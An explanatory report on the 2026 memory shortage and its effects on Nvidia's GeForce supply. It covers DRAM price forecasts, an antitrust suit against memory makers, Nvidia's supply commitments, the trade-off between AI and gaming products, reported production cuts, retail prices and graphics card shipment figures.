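The two forecasts are partly compatible, since prices can fall from an extreme level while memory is still scarce. Micron benefits if customers believe the shortage will last, because it is selling them multi-year agreements. But TrendForce has underestimated price rises, and had to raise its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 considerably. Neither company expects memory to get cheaper before late 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects quarterly price rises of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5%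 and 0–5% in 2027, which would leave prices between 8% and 31% higher at the end of the year than at the start.

Two months before Kress's February remark, Micron told investors that memory supply would stay well short of demand through 2026 and beyond. That is a much longer shortage than the "couple quarters" Kress mentioned. She may have been talking only about the memory Nvidia had secured. If she meant the whole market, she was more optimistic than Micron, one of Nvidia's own suppliers.

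### The antitrust lawsuit

Some buyers believe the makers created part of the shortage on purpose. In June 2026, 17 US consumers filed a proposed class action in California against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. According to TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026), they accuse the companies of jointly restricting ordinary DRAM since 2022 under the pretext of expanding HBM, and say that prices rose by about 700% in four years. The plaintiffs argue that each maker cut supply "contrary to all economic and business logic", as quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). They cite, for example, Micron's closure of Crucial, its consumer memory brand, when the business was more profitable than ever.

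Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reported that the makers asked the court to dismiss the case as a "repackaged version" of one that a federal appeals court had already rejected. In that earlier case, buyers accused the same three companies of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in 2022, according to *Making History*, a page by Samsung's law firm, O'Melveny.

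US law allows competitors to cut production at the same time if each decides to independently. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) explains that they are relying on the shift to HBM as evidence of one. The high margins on ordinary DRAM seem to help their case, because a maker acting alone might have been expected to produce more of it. However, the makers had agreed to supply HBM before ordinary DRAM became so profitable, and they couldn't easily break those contracts. Three companies facing the same AI customers could well have made the same choice independently.

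Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reports that Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case in November 2026, finding that the plaintiffs had some new evidence and that collusion was plausible. The ruling does not establish that the companies broke the law.

### Who buys the memory on a graphics card

Nvidia has long sold many of its board partners the GPU and the memory together. In late November 2025, a Chinese leaker known as Golden Pig Upgrade claimed that Nvidia had stopped including memory and that partners now had to find their own. Many hardware sites repeated the claim, but it didn't come from Nvidia or a named partner.

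In February 2026, Nvidia's spokesperson talked about working with suppliers on memory for GeForce. The company would have had less reason to mention this if it had left its partners to obtain all the memory themselves. It could still have helped them obtain memory without buying it, or supplied some partners and not others. Nvidia probably remained involved in obtaining memory, but nobody outside the companies seems to know exactly how the arrangements changed.

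Who buys the memory affects which companies run short, though not how many chips each card needs. Nvidia is one of the memory makers' most important customers and can negotiate for all its partners at once. A large partner such as Asus also buys memory for its laptops, so it has contacts and some bargaining power. A small company that makes only graphics cards would probably pay more or wait longer if it had to buy its own memory.

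Whether Nvidia sells memory with its GPUs also affects its reported gaming revenue. Suppose Nvidia sells a kit of a GPU and memory for $400, of which $80 is for the memory, and then switches to selling the GPU alone for $320. Its revenue would fall by 20% even if partners built as many cards as before. If Nvidia kept selling kits and passed on higher memory prices, its revenue could rise while the number of cards fell.

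## How Nvidia divides scarce supply between AI systems and gaming

In February 2026, Nvidia warned that gaming products would be scarce and also reported that its orders for future supply had almost doubled in three months. Both could be true because most of what Nvidia was buying could not be used in GeForce cards.

### What the supply commitments cover

Supply commitments are what Nvidia has contracted to pay suppliers for parts and manufacturing capacity that it hasn't received yet.

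| Nvidia's quarter ending | Supply commitments |
|---|---:|
| 26 October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion |

The October 2025 figure comes from *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary on the anonymous memory wiki. The April and July figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the latest comes from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, but that total isn't a measure of parts on order, because Nvidia lists cloud services, data centre leases and investments in other companies separately from supply.

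These figures cover the whole company. Nvidia did not state gaming's share of them in its annual report or its February and August commentaries, so outsiders cannot work out how many GeForce parts it had ordered.

The totals also grow when prices rise or contracts get longer, even if the number of parts bought each year stays the same. If the price of memory doubles, Nvidia has to commit twice as much money for the same chips. In August, Kress told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further the following year, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Similarly, a company that buys $30 billion of parts a year and moves from one-year to three-year contracts raises its commitments from $30 billion to $90 billion without getting more chips in any year. Of the $279 billion in commitments in July, Nvidia expected to pay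 $92 billion in the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and about $12 billion later.

Nvidia attributed the jump in its supply commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion mainly to memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, goes a little further, describing the whole $279 billion as mainly long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and other memory makers. But Kress told an analyst on the August call that the commitments were for building Vera Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell AI systems, that year and the next. GeForce cards can't use the memory in Vera Rubin, which is HBM for its GPUs and LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also found in laptops and phones, for its main processors.

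In February, Kress attributed the larger commitments to "longer demand visibility", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). She still expected "advanced architectures" to be in tight supply, so even after nearly doubling its orders, Nvidia wouldn't have enough for its newest products, let alone a surplus for gaming.

### Michael Burry's objection

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, objected that Nvidia can't cancel these commitments, so if demand falls, it would have to pay for parts it couldn't sell. This happened to Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment in the dot-com boom, which took a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess inventory in 2001.

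Nvidia has had a smaller loss of this kind itself. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations after the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China. However, Nvidia has long said in its annual reports that some manufacturing agreements let it change or cancel its requirements before it places a firm order, sometimes at a cost.

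Nvidia says demand is well above what it can supply. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. She raised the growth figure to 75% in November, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. By then she was also interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned that month.

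A rough calculation supports Nvidia for fiscal 2028. Revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and Nvidia's forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. In August, Nvidia expected to keep 72–73% of revenue after production costs, which implies production costs of about $200 billion. Its July commitments for fiscal 2028 were $87 billion, so revenue could come in at less than half the forecast before Nvidia had ordered too much, as long as the parts suited what customers still wanted. Nvidia has added a lot of commitments since July, so the margin may now be smaller.

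Burry's objection is stronger for later years. About $100 billion of the July commitments fell due after fiscal 2028, the last year for which Nvidia had given a forecast, and Nvidia's customers can generally cancel their orders at little cost. Kress said that AI laboratories that Nvidia expected to support with its own balance sheet would provide roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. If they ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose sales and have to honour its guarantees at the same time. She argued that other customers could use the equipment instead, but they might not need it if demand fell everywhere at once.

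Gamers wouldn't necessarily benefit soon from such a fall, since memory makers would still need months to produce more GDDR7.

### What 96 GB of GDDR7 can earn

Nvidia has to decide how to divide its limited supply of GDDR7 memory among its products. Its top professional card, the RTX PRO 6000, uses 96 GB. The table compares that card's price with the total price of the gaming cards that could be made with the same amount of memory. The GeForce prices are Nvidia's US launch prices, and the professional price is roughly what US dealers charged in 2025.

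| Card | Memory per card | Cards from 96 GB | Price per card | Total | Total per GB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 8 | $549 | $4,392 | $46 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 6 | $999 | $5,994 | $62 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 3 | $1,999 | $5,997 | $62 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1 | About $8,500 | About $8,500 | About $89 |

The professional card brings in about 42% more than the RTX 5080s or 5090s and nearly twice as much as the RTX 5070s. The RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 use the same GPU design, so making one professional card instead of the RTX 5090s also leaves two large GPUs for other products. If these GPUs were the scarce part, Nvidia would have a much bigger incentive to make professional cards, because each GPU would bring in $8,500 of sales instead of $1,999.

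List prices differ from Nvidia's revenue and profit. Shops, distributors and board partners all take a share of a GeForce card's price, and the partner also pays for the cooler and circuit board. Nvidia probably keeps a larger share of the price of a professional card, because it sells most of them as finished products. If it received half the list price of gaming cards and 80% of the list price of professional cards, it would get about $3,000 from three RTX 5090s and $6,800 from one RTX PRO 6000. These shares are invented, but they show how the table could understate the incentive.

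Rising memory prices affect cheaper cards most. If GDDR7 prices rose by $10 per GB, the cards in each row of the table would cost another $960 to make. That is 22% of the total for the RTX 5070s, 16% for the RTX 5080s or 5090s, and 11% for the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia could absorb the increase much more easily on an RTX PRO 6000 than on an RTX 5070.

The same incentive favors cards with less memory within the GeForce range. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti launched at $429 and the 8 GB version at $379. With 96 GB of memory, Nvidia's partners can build six of the larger cards, worth $2,574, or twelve of the smaller ones, worth $4,548. In a memory shortage, they therefore have the least incentive to serve buyers who want plenty of memory at a low price.

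But higher revenue per gigabyte helps Nvidia only while there are enough buyers. A company might buy a few hundred RTX PRO 6000s for its engineers and then need no more for years, whereas millions of people buy gaming cards. TrendForce found in July that orders connected with the RTX PRO 6000 had been weaker than expected. Nvidia would also have reasons to keep selling GeForce cards even when other products earned more in a given quarter. AMD could take its customers if shops ran out of GeForce cards, and many programmers first learn to use Nvidia's software on a gaming PC.

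Higher shop prices can also reverse the ranking. Three RTX 5090s at $2,833 each would match the price of one $8,500 professional card. But Nvidia would gain from higher shop prices only if it charged its partners more. Otherwise the partners and shops would keep the difference.

### Why HBM products compete less directly

Data centres provided about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and everything else brought in roughly $8.2 billion, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Most of the AI systems Nvidia sells to data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they compete with GeForce cards for memory makers' wafers rather than for finished GDDR7 chips.

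AI systems and gaming cards can also compete for factory capacity, because TSMC makes the RTX 50 GPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell data centre GPUs on closely related production processes. A Blackwell data centre GPU consists of two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. The same amount of silicon could make about four GPUs for RTX 5080 cards, which launched at $999 each.

Nvidia's revenue from an AI GPU is far higher than from a gaming GPU. For a planned data centre in Ohio, Nvidia expects each generation of equipment to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. These GPUs will be later models than Blackwell, and the revenue includes processors and networking. Even so, if wafers had been the only limit on its AI business, Nvidia would have had very little financial reason to make gaming GPUs.

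Unlike GeForce GPUs, AI GPUs also need CoWoS, a TSMC process that joins the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. When there isn't enough CoWoS capacity, extra wafers can't become AI GPUs, so Nvidia can use them for gaming without losing AI sales.

This protection for GeForce may be weakening. In November 2026, Nvidia announced wider agreements with six suppliers, including Amkor and SPIL for additional advanced packaging, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). More packaging capacity lets Nvidia turn more wafers into AI GPUs. However, Vera Rubin's GPUs use a newer, 3-nanometre process, so Nvidia should gradually need fewer of the older wafers for AI. That change had only begun by October. Shilov puts Vera Rubin revenue at $20 billion for the quarter, less than a fifth of data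 centre revenue.

### Where professional cards compete directly

Nvidia's professional cards compete with GeForce for memory because both use GDDR7. The RTX PRO 6000 comes in workstation and server versions, both with 96 GB. During the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia also launched an RTX PRO 5000 with 72 GB, as much memory as six RTX 5070s have. Kress described it as a card for AI developers who run language models. Nvidia counts workstation cards as "professional visualization", but some of this business is AI.

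The 96 GB and 72 GB professional cards use 3 GB memory chips, while the desktop RTX 50 cards of 2025 use 2 GB chips, so a partner can't just put chips meant for a professional card on an RTX 5080. But memory makers can produce either size on their GDDR7 lines.

Professional visualization revenue was $1,321 million in that quarter, up 159% from a year earlier and 74% from the previous quarter, according to NVIDIA. The increase from the previous quarter was $561 million, while gaming revenue fell by $538 million. These similar amounts could suggest that Nvidia moved memory from gaming to professional visualization, but they don't prove it.

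The extra professional cards could have used a significant amount of memory, equal to about a tenth of what gaming used. If the extra $561 million had all come from RTX PRO 6000s at $8,500 each, Nvidia would have sold 66,000 more of them, using about 6.3 million GB of GDDR7. Assuming $60 of revenue per GB, gaming would have used about 62 million GB in the same quarter.

This estimate is crude, and the match is probably a coincidence. Professional visualization revenue also includes the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer that uses LPDDR5X rather than GDDR7 and had gone on sale in October. The fall in gaming revenue probably came mostly from partners running down their holiday stock, and sales of professional cards could have risen just as much even if there had been plenty of memory for both. The figures show that professional cards are a fast-growing competing use of GDDR7, but they don't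 show that these cards took memory from GeForce that winter.

AI systems and gaming continued to compete for Nvidia's scarce supply in the summer. Nvidia reported strong sales of Blackwell workstations in the quarter to July 2026, while high memory and system prices slowed sales of consumer PCs.

Nvidia had also planned a much larger AI product with GDDR7. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for the stage in which an AI model reads a long prompt before it starts to answer. Each was to have 128 GB of GDDR7, and Nvidia planned a rack with 144 of them for the end of 2026. One rack would have used as much GDDR7 as 1,152 RTX 5080s.

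Rubin CPX now seems not to be competing with gaming cards for GDDR7, at least in 2026. Kress didn't include it when she listed the parts of the Vera Rubin platform in August. She did include a chip based on technology licensed from Groq, and said that racks of these chips were in full production. The Groq chips use memory built into the processor instead of GDDR7. Nvidia may bring CPX back in a later generation, but it is a poor explanation for a shortage that began months before its planned launch. Even so, TrendForce found in October that AI chips were still driving demand for GDDR7.

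### Did Nvidia cause the GeForce shortage?

Many gamers believe that Nvidia chose to restrict the supply of GeForce cards to sell more AI products. The opposing view is that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron decided how much GDDR7 to make, and Nvidia had to work with the amount available.

Nvidia's effort to remove obstacles for AI is the best evidence that it made a choice. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the company as committing billions to reserve capacity at nearly every stage of AI production through 2028. Nvidia also unveiled its own version of HBM in August, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026). Nvidia announced nothing comparable for the GDDR7 on gaming cards. Some of the new capacity, such as capacity for the substrates that connect a GPU to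 its circuit board, might eventually help GeForce too, but that wasn't the stated purpose.

Nvidia also helped create the memory shortage it complained about. Kress said in August that the growth of AI was causing much of the shortage, and called tight supply "a symptom of the same demand surge" behind Nvidia's growth. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* makes the same point more bluntly. Memory makers moved wafers away from GDDR7 partly because Nvidia and its customers were paying so much for other memory.

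One argument that Nvidia had little choice is that its own AI business couldn't get enough parts either. Huang said in August that "our entire supply chain is challenged" (Fortune, 2026) and that growth would be much higher without the constraints. His answer in the transcript was about capacity in general, though PC Gamer took him to mean memory. Elsewhere on the call, he also described the difficulty of securing land and power for data centres.

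Nvidia's margin forecast suggests that it couldn't dictate terms to the memory makers. In August the company expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year because component costs had risen so much. If Nvidia had ordered less HBM, gamers might have gained little, because other AI chip companies and cloud providers would probably have bought much of what it left.

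However, Nvidia could have offered more for GDDR7. Paying an extra $10 per GB for enough memory to make 10 million 16 GB cards would have cost $1.6 billion, and Nvidia returned nearly $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter to July alone. Memory makers had found server DRAM more profitable, but they might well have kept more GDDR7 lines running for a guaranteed order at a high enough price. Nvidia would have had to order months in advance and either accept lower profits on GeForce or charge more for it.

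That delay matters in judging who was responsible for the shortage. In early 2026, Nvidia could do little about the total supply of GDDR7 for the next few months, but it could still decide how much of its share went to professional cards. By the autumn it had had time to sign long-term contracts, and it signed them on a very large scale, with AI as the declared purpose. There is no good evidence that Nvidia deliberately withheld GDDR7 from gamers, but the longer the shortage lasted, the more it reflected Nvidia's decision about which customers were worth paying extra to supply.

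## Production, launches and prices after the warning

Nearly three weeks before Kress's warning, The Information reported that Nvidia would not launch a new gaming GPU in 2026 and was already making fewer of its existing ones. In late November, Nvidia's current range was still the RTX 50 cards from 2025, and the two fastest cost about double their launch prices or more.

### The Information's report and the missing launches

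The Information relied on "two people with direct knowledge of the matter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year*. It made four claims:

- Nvidia planned no new gaming GPU for 2026, its first such gap in nearly three decades.
- It had delayed an improved version of the RTX 50 range, with the code name "Kicker".
- The next generation, the RTX 60 series, would miss its target of mass production by late 2027.
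- Nvidia was cutting production of RTX 50 GPUs.

Nvidia has often sold improved versions of its cards under the name "Super", and rumours in 2025 pointed to an 18 GB RTX 5070 Super and perhaps a 24 GB RTX 5080 Super. The existing designs could reach both capacities with 3 GB memory chips instead of 2 GB ones, since six chips make 18 GB and eight make 24 GB. Nvidia could therefore have made these cards without a new GPU, but each would have used 50% more memory than the ordinary version, so postponing them was an easy way to save memory.

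The games site IGN went further than the report, titling its article *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 Super Is Probably Dead, Thanks to AI*. TrendForce News describes the refresh only as delayed.

The IGN article includes Nvidia's full response, which is blunter than the summaries: "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained." Nvidia didn't deny any of the four claims. It said it was still shipping every GeForce model, but it could do that while making fewer cards.

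Nvidia used the same words to answer a different rumour, that it had discontinued the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. Asus also publicly denied the rumour. The Escapist's *Nvidia and Asus shutdown reports that the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti* concluded that the cards would simply be hard to find.

The refresh had still not appeared by the end of October. There was a new rumour that a 24 GB RTX 5080 would replace the 16 GB card, but Nvidia had announced no such plans, according to 3DM's *英伟达在线商店撤下RTX 5080，美国最低报价逼近2000美元* (2026).

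Dates for the RTX 60 series come from leakers and anonymous sources rather than Nvidia. In the IGN article, the well-known leaker kopite7kimi expected the first cards in the second half of 2027. PC Gamer interpreted The Information's report as pointing to 2028. On 25 November 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that mass production could slip beyond the end of 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. The Information had made much the same claim nine months earlier, so the newspaper's report is weak evidence of a further delay.

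### Supply in the first months of 2026

The first figures for production cuts came from unconfirmed trade reports. In late 2025, several outlets reported that Nvidia was considering cutting gaming GPU production by up to 40% in 2026. In January, another report said Nvidia was giving its board partners 15–20% fewer GPUs. Nvidia published no figures of its own, and the two estimates may use different baselines, so the lower one doesn't show that Nvidia had chosen a smaller cut.

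HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, reported that Nvidia was choosing which cards to make according to how much memory they needed. Windows Central, citing HKEPC, said Nvidia would favour the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5080, keep making the RTX 5090, and give low priority to the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. Nvidia didn't confirm this either, but it makes commercial sense because the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080 both need 16 GB, and the RTX 5080 launched at $250 more.

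Better evidence came on 27 February, two days after Nvidia's warning, in the annual results of the card maker PC Partner. The Singapore-based company owns the Zotac, Inno3D and Manli brands and also makes cards for other companies. Unlike Kress, PC Partner named memory as the cause of the shortage, saying that memory makers had cut production of graphics memory because of demand for HBM. It expected card prices to keep rising, to make up for lower volumes, "throughout the year until the supply of graphic memory improves".

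It had also prepared for a shortage. At the end of 2025 its inventories were worth HK$1,692 million (about $216 million), twice as much as a year earlier. The company said it was holding more finished cards because it expected a supply constraint in 2026, and it had borrowed more to buy GPUs before the end of the year. Inventories also rose because RTX 50 products cost more than the ones they replaced, and because goods took longer to reach and leave its new factory in Indonesia.

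These accounts offer some evidence about why Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 13% in the quarter to 25 January. Nvidia said channel inventory had come down after the holidays, yet PC Partner was building up stock in December. PC Partner said it had received more GPUs before the end of the year, which doesn't suggest that Nvidia was already struggling to deliver. One company's stock on 31 December isn't enough to establish why revenue fell, especially as the company could have sold a lot of cards in January.

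### PC Partner's August results and the other shortages

PC Partner published its results for the first half of 2026 on 14 August (PC Partner, *Financial Statements and Related Announcement*, 2026). The table shows changes from the first half of 2025, as reported in Schräer's *Grafikkartenhersteller warnt vor Engpässen & Preiserhöhungen* (2026). The revenue figure for PC Partner's own brands is calculated from the other two figures in the row.

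| PC Partner's graphics cards | Cards sold | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own brands | −18.4% | +10.7% | About −10% |
| Cards made for other companies | −38.4% | +181% | +73.9% |
| All graphics cards | | | +3.1% |

Customers ordered many more of the expensive models, so the 181% rise doesn't mean that the price of any particular card almost tripled. *PC Partner expects AI server to start contributing in 2H26* (Ng, 2026) reports that the average price of these cards had reached about $580. That implies an average of about $206 a year earlier, which suggests that most of the cards were then budget models.

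PC Partner also said that shipments in the half-year had "declined substantially" from the previous six months and that availability was likely to fall further in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages*. It expected "even more severe shortages" of entry-level cards, on which higher memory costs are hardest to absorb.

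Notebookcheck's *Graphics card makers warn of looming shortage* lists GPUs, CPUs and other components, along with memory, as being in short supply. PC Partner said that delivery times for CPUs, ordinary memory and other key parts had become "significantly longer". The shortages also disrupted the company's production of mini-PCs.

A shortage of CPUs mostly reduces demand for graphics cards, because shops can't finish gaming PCs without CPUs, whereas a shortage of GPUs limits how many cards a partner can build. PC Partner also said that higher component costs were slowing consumer demand. Buyers who put off a new PC because of its price also don't buy the graphics card for it.

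A memory shortage may partly explain the GPU shortage. Ng attributes the fall in PC Partner's own-brand sales to smaller GPU allocations from Nvidia, and reports that entry-level GPUs had become harder to get from both Nvidia and AMD. If Nvidia had enough memory for only 80,000 cards, it would have little reason to send its partners 100,000 GPUs. Partners would then see a GPU shortage even though Nvidia could have made more.

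PC Partner shipped its first AI servers in July, and management wanted them to provide about 15% of revenue in the second half of the year.

### The RTX 5080's disappearance from Nvidia's store

In late October 2026, Nvidia removed the RTX 5080 from its online store, including from the product filters, as it had already done with the RTX 5090. The RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5070 were out of stock too, but still listed. 3DM reported speculation that Nvidia was ending production of the RTX 5080 and possibly the RTX 5090.

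Nvidia told IGN that the RTX 5080 was still available but that supply was constrained, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026). Nvidia gave a similar explanation in September 2025, when it removed several of its own-brand Founders Edition cards from the store and then told Tom's Hardware that they were out of stock rather than discontinued.

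So a missing listing is poor evidence that Nvidia has stopped making a GPU. It still matters to buyers, because Nvidia's store had sold Founders Edition cards at list price. Without them, buyers had to rely on board partners' cards at whatever price shops were charging.

### The November report of another cut

In late November, a post on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for hardware distributors, claimed that Nvidia had told its board partners to expect 20–30% fewer gaming GPUs from November to January. TechPowerUp reported the claim on 25 November. Nvidia had not confirmed the cut by the start of December.

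The post covered only China. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia might make similar cuts elsewhere, as it had before, but a cut in one country can also mean Nvidia is sending more cards to others. According to *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026), the post didn't name any models.

It is tempting to combine this cut with the one reported in January. If both figures were right, applied to the same partners, and supply hadn't changed in between, partners would be getting 32–44% fewer GPUs than before January:

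0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

But there is no good reason to assume all of that, because supply could have recovered or fallen further in the ten months between the reports.

Other signs from China suggest that stocks really were low. Faisal cites a distributor, ChannelGate, as saying that MSI's allocations there had almost run out. One distributor had received only two or three models in its latest delivery, and the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti was the main card still arriving in meaningful numbers. HKEPC had expected Nvidia to favour that card and the RTX 5080, but the RTX 5080 had become scarce by the autumn.

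A shortage of memory may not have been the only reason for the November cut. Commercial Times reported that customers were waiting 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell AI products. Industry sources expected Nvidia to use the wafers saved on gaming GPUs for data centre chips. If so, more GDDR7 alone would not have restored the supply of GeForce cards.

### Prices in the shops

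The table compares US prices with Nvidia's US launch prices.

| Date | Card | US price | Launch price | Multiple of launch price |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2026 | RTX 5070 Ti, cheapest versions at Newegg | $830 | $749 | 1.1 |
| 30 July 2026 | RTX 5090, premium model | Over $4,300 | $1,999 | 2.2 |
| Late October 2026 | RTX 5080, cheapest at several retailers | $1,980 | $999 | 2.0 |
| After July 2026 | RTX 5090, cheapest | $5,000 | $1,999 | 2.5 |

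The first price comes from Windows Central and the second from *Nvidia's fastest graphics cards get US price increase at Best Buy, Amazon* (Khullar, 2026). Premium models have better coolers and cost more than the list price even when cards are plentiful, so the July figure somewhat overstates the increase. Khullar also found that the Astral, a premium RTX 5080 from Asus, already cost more than the RTX 5090's list price.

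The October figure is more useful because it is the lowest price in a survey, reported by 3DM, of Micro Center, Best Buy, Newegg and other US retailers. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, found almost the same price and noted that stock was limited. By then, an RTX 5080 cost about as much as an RTX 5090 had at launch.

The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. At one point the card disappeared from US online retailers, and third-party sellers asked for as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. That asking price doesn't show that anyone paid it. In Japan, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost about $7,500 around the start of December, roughly three times its recommended price there, according to Faisal.

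Gamers were competing for these cards with people who wanted them for AI work. According to TrendForce News, universities, start-ups and technology units of Chinese state-owned companies had come to rely on Nvidia's latest gaming GPUs for AI because US export controls kept its best AI chips out of China. The RTX 5090 is the most useful desktop card in the range for running large models because it has twice as much memory as any other. A buyer who wants it for work may pay a price that few gamers would.

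Prices of cheaper cards also rose. In one round of increases during 2026, the median price of Newegg's RTX 5070 listings rose by 36% and that of its RTX 5060 listings by 27%, according to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%*. A median is a better guide than any single listing, but these medians are based on asking prices, so overpriced cards that remain unsold can push them up.

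By August, some shops were charging more than the suggested price even for the entry-level RTX 5050 and AMD Radeon RX 9050, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026).

Wholesale prices in China rose sharply in November. Faisal reports that Colorful, a large Chinese board partner, charged distributors about $420 more for an RTX 5080 and nearly $500 more for an RTX 5090 D V2, a version of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market. The RTX 5080 increase equalled 42% of the card's US launch price. Another partner, Galax, was considering similar increases. TechPowerUp mentions planned RTX 50 price rises of up to $500 that month.

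### How much of the increase came from memory

The cheapest RTX 5080 in October cost $981 more than at launch. Each card has 16 GB of GDDR7, so the memory's price would have had to rise by about $61 per GB to explain the whole increase.

Faisal says GDDR7 prices rose by more than 150%. If a 150% rise added $61 per GB, the memory would originally have cost about $41 per GB, or $654 for the whole card. That can't be right, because the card's $999 launch price also had to cover a large GPU, a circuit board, a cooler and everyone's profit. If GDDR7 had instead risen to 4.5 times its old price, as Counterpoint's figures imply for DRAM in general, the original memory would still have cost about $280, more than a quarter of the launch price.

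Sellers often add a percentage to their costs, so an extra dollar of memory cost can raise the retail price by more than a dollar. Even so, higher memory costs probably explain only part of the RTX 5080's price increase. The rest comes from the shortage of cards, which lets sellers charge more and sell to the buyers willing to pay the most.

Jon Peddie, who runs the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, also suspected that prices had risen by more than memory costs. His firm found that graphics card revenue rose 76% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of cards rose 28%, according to Schräer. The average card brought in about 38% more (1.76 ÷ 1.28). Some of this could reflect a shift towards expensive models, as happened at PC Partner.

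PC Partner's profits fit Peddie's suspicion. Its net profit more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to HK$545.5 million, while revenue rose only 1.5%, which wouldn't normally happen if the company were merely passing on higher costs. But PC Partner had also stocked up on GPUs and finished cards before the shortage got worse, and could sell them at 2026 prices. If that was the main reason for the increase in profit, its profit margin should shrink as it replaces the old stock with more expensive parts.

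### How many cards the industry shipped

Peddie doubted that shipments of consumer graphics cards were falling at all. His firm's worldwide counts, which include cards with AMD and Intel GPUs, are fairly steady up to the first quarter of 2026.

| Calendar quarter | Graphics cards shipped worldwide |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 12.0 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 11.5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.8 million |

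The counts for 2025 come from Jon Peddie Research (2025) and GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*, and the latest from Schräer. The 28% increase over a year is measured from a low starting point of about 9.2 million cards in the first quarter of 2025, when Nvidia and its partners were only beginning to sell the RTX 50 range. The latest shipments were less than 2% below those of the third quarter of 2025.

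This is hard to reconcile with a cut of 15–20% in January, let alone 40%, but it doesn't rule out such a cut. Partners such as PC Partner had GPUs in stock and could keep building cards for a while after Nvidia sent them fewer. The quarter also ended only five weeks after Nvidia's warning. PC Partner's figures cover three more months, and its market share could have changed. Both sets of figures could be correct if most of the decline came in the spring.

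Jon Peddie Research lowered its long-term forecast for graphics card shipments. In December 2025 it expected them to fall by an average of 0.7% a year from 2024 to 2029, or about 3% in total. In its next quarterly report it expected a decline of 5.9% a year from 2024 to 2028, or about 22% in total.

### Laptops, rival brands and older cards

According to *Kryzys?* (Wedelek, 2026), Jon Peddie Research counted shipments of 75.5 million PC GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, 10.4% more than in the first. Laptop GPU shipments rose by 16.8%, while desktop GPU shipments fell by 4%. Most of these GPUs are integrated graphics, which are built into the processor and have no memory of their own, so the figures mainly reflect sales of ordinary PCs.

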